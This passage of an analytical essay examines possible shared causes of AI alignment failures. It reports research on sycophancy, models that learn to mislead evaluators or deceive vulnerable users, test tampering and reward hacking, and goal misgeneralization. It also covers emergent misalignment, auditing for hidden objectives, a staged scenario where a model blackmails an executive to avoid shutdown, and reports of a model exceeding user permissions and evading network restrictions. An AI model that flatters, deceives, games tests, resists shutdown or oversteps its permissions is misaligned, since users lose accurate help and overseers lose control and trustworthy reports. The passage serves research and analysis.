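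They also tested what happens when a flawed judge selects among many replies. They instructed a model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and had the reward model behind Claude 2 choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have reduced this to about 25 percent.

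However, when Sharma and colleagues started from an ordinary model, using the same reward model to select responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta objected in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreement is often appropriate, since the user may be right. They regraded three human preference datasets, taking account of whether the user's claim was valid, and counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.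 Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate.

In one exception, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. So human error depends on who does the rating and what they have been asked to do. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. The remaining bias could still be harmful, because optimization can amplify a small but consistent bias, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data.

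The researchers trained models on the judgments of an AI. An AI model wrote marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of these instructions rewarded agreement. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that stressed the value and another with instructions that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time and the second group 36.9 percent, and the first group's rate was higher for every value. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen ones gave mixed results, but training on an AI's judgments can still make a model flatter people when nobody asked for flattery.

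Models can also pick up sycophancy from training data unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces some sycophancy to the choice of the "teacher" model that generates the data. The teacher may itself have learned to flatter from human ratings, so those ratings could still be the original source. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that disabling a few attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. This suggests that flattery has a fairly separate mechanism, but it doesn't identify the training that produced it.

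In the best-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. In its post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the claim about raters well, but it is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without that feedback.

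### Wrong answers that persuade

Human evaluation can fail even when a model doesn't flatter its evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

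Training made the answers more convincing but barely more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. With a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted 70.2 percent of wrong answers to the questions, up from 46.7 percent before training. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The trained models produced more plausible fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators tended to run a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

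Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comes close to the removal test and is the strongest evidence that flaws in the evaluation caused the persuasive errors.

Training here favours the same errors that people will later miss. *AI Deception* treats gaps in supervision as a trigger for deception, alongside incentives and capabilities, so it does not trace deception to a single cause. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that weak supervision can also create the incentive to deceive.

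### Learning which users to deceive

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, but users reveal a lot about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users gave worse ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

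In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2 percent of them would reward it for doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their habits while treating everyone else properly. The selection calculation would lead us to expect little harm from so few bad ratings because it averages over raters, but this model could tell raters apart and treat them differently.

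Real users might behave differently from the simulated ones. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found related behaviour in 14 existing models without further training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

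### How well the claim survives the tests

Removing evaluation errors reduced persuasive mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and a perfect judge reduced sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues' selection test. Neither study measured sycophancy, persuasive mistakes and concealment together while changing only the quality of evaluation. An experiment that did so would test the claim that weak human evaluation produces all three.

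Williams and colleagues came closest to such a comparison, and their result is discouraging. They found that models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests. The tests may have missed behaviour aimed at a few users, or manipulation and ordinary flattery may not reliably occur together.

The evidence is also mixed on whether weakening the proposed cause reduces the failure. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models matched the judge's scores more closely, and the later loss in those scores shrank smoothly. But in the therapy setting, making vulnerable users much rarer did not stop the model from exploiting the few who remained. Sycophancy can also occur without the proposed cause, since some of it appears before reinforcement learning from human ratings.

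The claim does better at predicting what happens after a repair. If it is right, the model should switch to another trick that its evaluator misses. Williams and colleagues used a second AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and started trying to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering worked better in some other settings, so this doesn't always happen.

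### When a program checks the answer

The most serious objection is that reward hacking persists when no person rates the output, as in coding tasks checked by a program. If human misjudgment were the shared cause, replacing human raters with a program should have removed this failure.

A defender can reply that people wrote the program. Wen and colleagues' coding experiment supports this reply. Its reward came from a program that ran the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose those tests because human evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests. The program's verdicts correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). In this case, the program reproduced a human weakness and the model learned to exploit it.

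The reply is harder to apply to some cases. A programmer may know that rewriting the tests is cheating and still fail to protect the test file. This is a mistake in securing the file, not in judging an answer. If "the limits of human evaluation" included everything the builders of a training system overlook, the phrase would cover almost any flaw in training.

Wang and colleagues make the wider claim explicitly, treating human raters, AI judges and programs all as flawed proxies. Stated this generally, the claim is nearly true by definition, like the appeal to Goodhart's law.

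The claim that alignment failures stem from the limits of human evaluation is more useful when it links each failure to a particular flaw. Wang and colleagues associate flattery and padding with human and AI preferences, invented reasoning with checks on final answers, and rewritten tests with systems that have access to tools. These links could be tested by training copies of a model on the same tasks and changing only the evaluator. Flattery should become rarer when a program replaces the raters, and shortcuts that fool the program should become more common. If every copy developed the same failures, that would cast serious doubt on the wider claim.

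The experiment with 20 pairs of marking instructions is a small version of this, and its results matched the prediction. But it measured only inappropriate agreement, so it doesn't show one failure replacing another. The wider claim also can't explain failures that arise before a model receives any reward, such as lies learned by imitation, and it doesn't predict which flaw a model will find first.

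Even if the prediction holds, "flawed proxies" would be a shared cause in a weaker sense than rater error, because fixing one flawed proxy doesn't fix the others. A developer could replace raters with a program and get rid of most flattery while leaving the test file open to tampering. Nobody can remove all flawed proxies at once, except in tasks such as Go, where the score is exactly what people want. Flattery and persuasive error can reasonably share an entry on a failure list when both come from the same raters, but test tampering needs a separate entry because it requires a different fix.

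## Testing whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Even a perfect evaluator can judge only what a system does in training. A system that performs perfectly there may have learned the intended goal or a different goal that produces the same behaviour, and its behaviour won't show which until conditions change. If the generalization gap is real, meaning that an AI's capabilities carry over to new conditions better than its alignment does, better rewards and raters would not prevent the most dangerous failures.

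### From general skill to loss of control

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. It would probably need no special training for its most impressive feats, just as evolution did not breed people for rocket engineering before they reached the moon. He calls this change the sharp left turn, and predicts that the system's alignment will fail at the same time. His argument, with one step that Yudkowsky states more fully, goes like this:

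1. Many tasks teach the same general skills. A system that learns to plan ahead in one game can use that skill in another game, or in a warehouse.
2. Reality corrects mistaken beliefs. A system that misjudges how quickly a lorry can stop will make wrong predictions, and training will adjust whatever produced them. In a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back".
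3. Nothing similar corrects goals. One system might want to run a chemical plant safely and another might want to blow it up, but both can have an equally accurate picture of the plant.
4. Greater skill gives a system reasons to work around its restraints. A trained habit of accepting shutdown, for example, gets in the way of most plans.

In Soares's story of a company that trains its systems in games, the same leap in ability causes the developers to lose both direction and corrigibility, but the two losses depend on different steps. Loss of direction requires only the third step, because nothing holds the system's goal in place when its circumstances change. Loss of corrigibility also requires the fourth. A method that made a system indifferent to shutdown would therefore prevent the loss of corrigibility but not the loss of direction.

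Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry, and could not have known that eating helped to spread their genes. Their descendants can understand this, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving. In his view, the abilities humans evolved on the savannah generalized well enough to take them to the moon, but their behaviour stopped matching genetic fitness.

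### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Capabilities generalize far, so a system becomes good at many things that nobody trained it to do.
- Alignment methods that worked on earlier systems fail when this happens.
- People cannot intervene in time, either because they don't notice the change or because they notice and can't fix the problem.

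If only the first claim is true, the system is powerful but may be safe. If the second is also true, its developers can no longer direct or correct it. Catastrophe also requires the third claim, that they cannot recover from this failure. Of the three, only the second, the failure of earlier alignment methods, could be a shared cause of the alignment failures on a list.

None of the three claims requires a sudden jump in abilities. Abilities might improve in every field at once, or leap forward when a system gains one skill that many others depend on, such as long-term memory. Either would leave people less time to react. But evidence that progress is gradual is mostly relevant to whether people can intervene, because alignment methods could still fail gradually.

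### How much evolution can tell us

The evolution analogy is meant to support the first two claims. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that it supports neither, because human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

An animal learns throughout its life, but most of that learning dies with it, and evolution then makes one small change to the genes of the species. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second over a generation of 20 years. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates for every update to the genes. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of this learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance

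1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

times as fast as biological evolution, or roughly 100,000 times in Pope's rounded figure. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run, so they have no billionfold waste to eliminate.

Pope also denies that people are an example of a trained system whose goals failed in new conditions. Each modern person's brain starts learning afresh in modern surroundings, not in the ancestral environment, so ancient and modern people resemble two training runs on different data. If so, the invention of condoms is weak evidence about whether a trained AI will keep its goals.

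One commenter on Pope's essay replied that humans have had a second jump, from early human groups to complex farming societies, which may need a more general explanation. Others dispute whether evolution failed at all. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans have not gone extinct and that most people still want children.

Soares's four steps concern learning in general, so rejecting the analogy does not refute them. It does leave them without an example, since he calls humans the "one real example of intelligence being developed". Pope is more hopeful. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. For instance, he expects training on human feedback to keep working when developers find a better balance between model size and the amount of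 data. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. He suggests that researchers test randomly chosen pairs.

Such tests would be useful, but most of the advances on the list make training cheaper or more efficient. They don't resemble the change that worries Soares, in which a system starts to master new fields on its own. Pope considers two ways AI ability could rise suddenly. AIs could help with AI research, or they could seek out or refine their own training data. He thinks both would be easier to manage than the human case, but considers the second riskier because feedback loops could lead an AI away from human values.

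### Why values might carry over further

Some critics think Soares has the comparison backwards. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge the argument that it is generally easier to know what people want than to know how to bring it about. Most of us know we are against a super-plague without having any idea how to make one. An AI that had learned this preference could apply it to plans that no human could carry out or even devise, so its alignment would generalize further than its capabilities.

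The weak point is the assumption that an AI that knows what people want will also care about it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI that arranges a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer video calls, but it has learned to book restaurants, so it misleads her about the risk of infection to get her to go. Soares similarly does not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because predicting what people approve of is a skill, and he expects skills to improve.

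Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that the two sides are imagining different amounts of autonomy. He describes intellectual progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. An AI that ran this loop by itself would keep discovering options that its training had never covered, and so would keep creating unfamiliar conditions for itself.

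If people take part in nearly every turn of the loop, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears. Alignment then never has to generalize very far, and the optimists' argument works well. But if the AI goes through a thousand turns alone, its original motives have to remain intact through all the discoveries it makes.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds the first humans, gives them drives such as a taste for sugar, checks that they behave well in Africa, and leaves for 100,000 years. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. Byrnes concedes that developers can supervise AIs far more closely than Ev supervised humans. But he expects people eventually to build AIs that run the whole loop on their own, and he leans towards pessimism about what happens then. At the time of writing, he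 thought publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree.

On this view, the gap depends partly on how developers use a system. The same model could stay aligned when it reports back every ten minutes but drift out of alignment when it works alone for a month.

### Coins, shields and trees

Experiments on small agents have at least shown that an agent's abilities can carry over to a new setting when the intended goal does not. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward, which was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random instead, the agent still ran the course competently but generally carried on to the end without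 collecting it.

A success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reported that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for the baseline agent. The small difference could come from getting better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from trying to get the coin.

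When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. The original levels varied a great deal in other ways, but the coin was always at the end. Extra variety helped only when getting the coin and reaching the end of the level required different actions.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained for 25 steps at a time almost always had monsters around them. In runs of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when they could have been collecting more apples. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and they behaved almost the same as agents trained for 200. In this case, the wrong goal became visible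 when runs were longer than in training, and training on longer runs corrected it.

The researchers also describe a case that nobody set up on purpose. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It did worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

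These two outcomes show why counting cases of goal misgeneralization can't establish that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Researchers use the term only if the agent remains competent, so they would class the agent with the flipped view as a capability failure, whatever its goal. Because the definition excludes such failures, the cases can't show how often abilities fail first. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples don't reveal how likely it is in practice.

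There is still good reason to worry more about wrong goals than about incompetence. Suppose a system plans with a model of the world and a separate estimate of what is valuable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a better world model would make the system less clumsy, but if its estimate of value were biased, it would pursue the wrong things more effectively. Ordinary improvements in generalization could then make matters worse.

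Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments separates the failure of a goal from the inability to recover from it. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave some trees standing. In other runs, the researchers stopped trees from growing back once they were all gone, so when the agent made the same mistake, it could not recover.

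### Restraint in newer models

Language models are far more capable than these agents and learn from far more varied material. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested whether good behaviour spreads from one field to another. It compared two models trained with equal computing power. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning data, while 5 percent of the other's data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that other teams or projects had built independently, and significantly worse on three. Its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

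In the clearest experiment, the added 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. This is evidence against the idea that alignment training teaches only shallow habits tied to particular situations.

The study is weaker evidence about the sharp left turn. The researchers compared models trained with the same amount of computing power, so they did not test how a sudden jump in ability affects alignment. The training examples were conversations, so we can't tell from the results how a model would behave after days of independent work. Alignment also may not generalize as a single trait. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107.

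*Selective Generalization* is less encouraging. It reports a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment in models trained to improve at something other than alignment, and finds that mixing alignment examples into the training data is not enough to prevent undesired changes. This is compatible with the OpenAI result that a small share of such data can help a great deal, because the data can improve alignment without fully protecting it.

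How far either result extends depends on how much the tests differ from eventual use. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to training a network to recognise forks. Most tests are like showing it a new fork of a familiar design from a familiar angle. Recognising a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder. The post treats the hope that a chatbot's training will carry over to running the world as roughly this kind of case.

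In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for complex work with little human help. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, internal tests found that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

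This is what we would expect if capabilities generalized further than alignment, but a simpler explanation is that training weakened the model's restraint directly. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Training that rewards a model for pushing past obstacles may teach it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other aims, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the choice as one between persistence and avoiding unauthorized behaviour. If so, outcome-based training is a likelier cause than a failure of restraint to carry over to new conditions. OpenAI said it would investigate what went wrong, and its findings could help distinguish these explanations.

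Mint also reports that, in simulations, AISI found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. A more capable model might complete more of these attacks just because it is better at hacking, so the comparison does not show whether GPT-6 Astra is also less restrained.

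These episodes are some evidence against the claim that people cannot intervene. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. When a different model got around its network restrictions in training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. That response was fast enough for a query to a chatbot, but it might be too slow for a system that could copy itself elsewhere.

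### What would count for or against the gap

The gap is a difference between how well capabilities and alignment generalize, so researchers can't remove it as they would a faulty reward. They can remove the ambiguity that allows it, by adding situations in which the intended goal and its rivals require different actions. This worked in CoinRun and in the world of apples and shields. But each experiment measured only one failure, so neither shows that a single cause produces several. Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced several failures together, but they did so by adding good training, which is closer to treating symptoms than to removing a cause.

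The evidence on whether larger changes in conditions cause more failure comes mainly from small environments. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and varied the size of the corner where the cheese could appear during training. Agents trained with a larger corner did better when the cheese could be anywhere, although they kept using location as a guide until the corner was quite large. So a bigger change between training and testing did produce more failure. Soares's argument, however, concerns the effect of greater ability, and testing that would require a series of increasingly capable models with the same alignment training.

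Alignment failures are not rare even without a gap between how far capabilities and alignment generalize. Models learn to flatter raters and exploit faulty tests during training, on the tasks that developers reward, before conditions have changed. The gap cannot be the cause of those failures, although it might make their consequences worse. It is still a plausible shared cause of loss of direction and loss of corrigibility, so a list that enters these as separate failures may be counting one change of conditions twice.

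Researchers could also test a prediction from Soares's story. In it, training the AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely carries over well to new situations, but training it to accept shutdown does not, because realism helps with almost any goal and accepting shutdown hinders most of them. Researchers could train both habits equally thoroughly and then give the model longer, less familiar work. If his explanation is right, the realism should last and the acceptance of shutdown should fade. If both lasted equally well, or faded equally fast, that would be evidence against the fourth step of his argument.

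Comparing a model's ability and restraint directly could also produce evidence against the claim. Suppose a model completes 90 of 100 familiar tasks, all of which can be done within its permissions, and stays within those permissions in 88 of the 90. It then completes 60 of 100 much longer and stranger tasks. If it stays within its permissions in only 30 of those 60, its restraint on tasks it can do has dropped from 98 to 50 percent. If it does so in 59, its restraint has stayed at 98 percent while its ability has fallen by a third, so alignment has generalized further than capability. The second result would be strong evidence against a gap that widens steadily with ability if it were repeated over several generations of models that could not tell they were being tested.

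It might not persuade Soares, who could answer that the sharp left turn had not happened yet. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. He admits that, inconveniently for his view, people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. Byrnes's version is easier to test because he says which ability matters. If AIs came to generate, select and build on their own ideas for months without supervision, and still wanted what their developers had trained them to want, he would have been wrong to lean towards pessimism.

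## Testing the opacity of learned goals as the shared cause

In the experiments with coins and shields, researchers identified an agent's learned goal by changing its surroundings and watching it pursue the wrong thing, rather than by inspecting its network. If opacity is the shared cause, alignment failures arise because learned goals can't be seen directly, but "opacity" covers two different claims.

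The weak claim is that developers miss failures because they cannot see what goals a network has learned, and the strong claim is that they cannot choose those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make the strong claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe AI as "grown" rather than designed. Yudkowsky makes both claims in point 17 of MIRI's edition of his list.

A developer might be able to choose a model's goals without being able to see them, or the reverse. Brewers made good beer for centuries without knowing what yeast was, and a doctor can see a tumour on a scan without being able to prevent the next one. Being unable to see a model's goals makes a harmful goal easier to miss but doesn't create it. The weak claim therefore describes an unrecoverability condition, and only the strong claim describes a cause.

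Good sight could still make up for some lack of choice, because developers could train several models and discard the bad ones. Suppose that 30 percent of training runs produce a harmful goal, and that an audit catches 95 percent of the bad models and passes all the good ones. The share of bad models among those that pass is

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percent. But if 99.9 percent of runs produced a harmful goal, 98 percent of the models that passed the same audit would be bad. The value of seeing goals therefore depends on how often training gets them right without anyone looking.

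### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) provided the best-known evidence that developers don't fully choose what a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humanity.

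Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it arose without outcome-based training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the flawed code alone can't explain the change. What the examples implied about their author seems to have mattered too, much as the framing of reward hacking did in the inoculation experiments.

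### Features that control the effect

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined what had changed inside the model, after first showing that the effect also occurs outside code. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each field led to misaligned answers in a 44-question test, while correct advice in the same fields did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

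They then looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many components called features. Theirs had 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after the harmful fine-tuning, and tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity in the middle layer, v is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it.

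Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The researchers called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one they compared.

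*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar experiment on another model, in which removing a single direction from the activations at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent.

The OpenAI researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains. Shifting the model towards a villain makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the villain character, including its other habits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls such directions "gateway features" and cites evidence that shifting a persona can reduce training error faster than learning only the narrow behaviour. This would explain why the change spreads to other behaviour without anyone intending it.

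The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1 percent in the insecure-code model, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading without fully undoing the original training.

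### One source or several

These results come closest so far to identifying a single internal source of varied misbehaviour, but different features produced different kinds of it. Amplifying the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. The kind of misbehaviour also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

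Later studies disagree about how much is shared. The experiment that cut misalignment to 0.25 percent also found that different harmful datasets led to nearly the same direction, but all its models started from one released model, which may have made them more alike. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice in Qwen2.5 models. Of the six pairs, code and medical advice overlapped substantially, and the other five overlapped weakly. A list with a separate entry for each of the four cases would count some of the same danger twice, but a single entry for all four would overstate how much they share.

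An appendix to the OpenAI study extends the question to reward hacking. The researchers compared two copies of an o3-mini model trained on the same programming tasks. The copy with a weak grader learned to cheat on about 80 percent of attempts, while the copy with a strict grader almost never tried to. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on code tests.

None of these models gave misaligned answers on the main test, whereas misalignment spread widely in the models from MacDiarmid and colleagues' production training. But the cheating models more often claimed to have answers they couldn't have obtained without tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way. The toxic persona was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a version that didn't cheat, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

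Amplifying the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o made the model remove safety checks more often, but it did not increase false claims about tools. Amplifying a separate feature, which responds to characters who lie, did increase those claims. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment therefore share some internal mechanisms, and deception seems to have some of its own. In the appendix, a model that scored zero for misalignment had still become more deceptive, so a misalignment test can miss deception.

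### Looking for goals that someone has hidden

Unlike researchers studying emergent misalignment, an auditor of a new model doesn't know in advance which behaviour to explain. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this harder task by training a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Teams with different kinds of access then tried to discover the model's objective. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI recount that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

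One model can't show how well auditing works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool, which used only the model's written output, raised this to 58.0 percent. In this tool, a helper AI wrote varied passages of text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference with models that had learned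 it from demonstrations. One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3 percent.

Skilled people could do better than these numbers, because the agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the agent failed to use. But ten guesses per run is generous, and a developer with a real model wouldn't have an answer key.

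### Reading what a model does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a newer technique. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer, they calculate

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where h is the activity in that layer, h_final is the activity in the last layer at the same point in the text or later, and E is an average over 1,000 passages. J measures how a small change in h usually affects what comes out. Multiplying the activity at any moment by J, and converting the result into words, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

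When they tried this on the model from Marks and colleagues' study, "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on the list for a version of the model without the hidden objective. They also examined MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model on ordinary coding requests and found words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its answers. Safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it.

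I am cautious about calling these words goals. In the reward-hacking model, the signal was already strong after training on documents about reward hacks, before the model had practised any hacking through reinforcement learning. The documents may have made it inclined to cheat, or may only have made it associate coding with cheating.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence that the words matter, because the researchers changed them and observed the effect. They placed the model in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its internal activity. After the researchers removed the patterns for those words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in the rest, so suspicion of a test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.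 A developer who looked only at the original answers would not have known that suspicion played a part.

The method has serious gaps:

- It finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so a plan without a short name may not show up.
- It lists words without showing how they relate. "Blackmail" could appear because a model is planning it or because it has noticed that someone else might.
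- A well-practised behaviour may bypass these patterns altogether. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named the wrong language but went on writing fluent Spanish.

The last gap worries me most because heavy training on a bad habit could make the habit automatic. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these patterns is sufficient. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mentions that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on another model, so those results don't depend on Anthropic's models alone.

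### Applying the four tests

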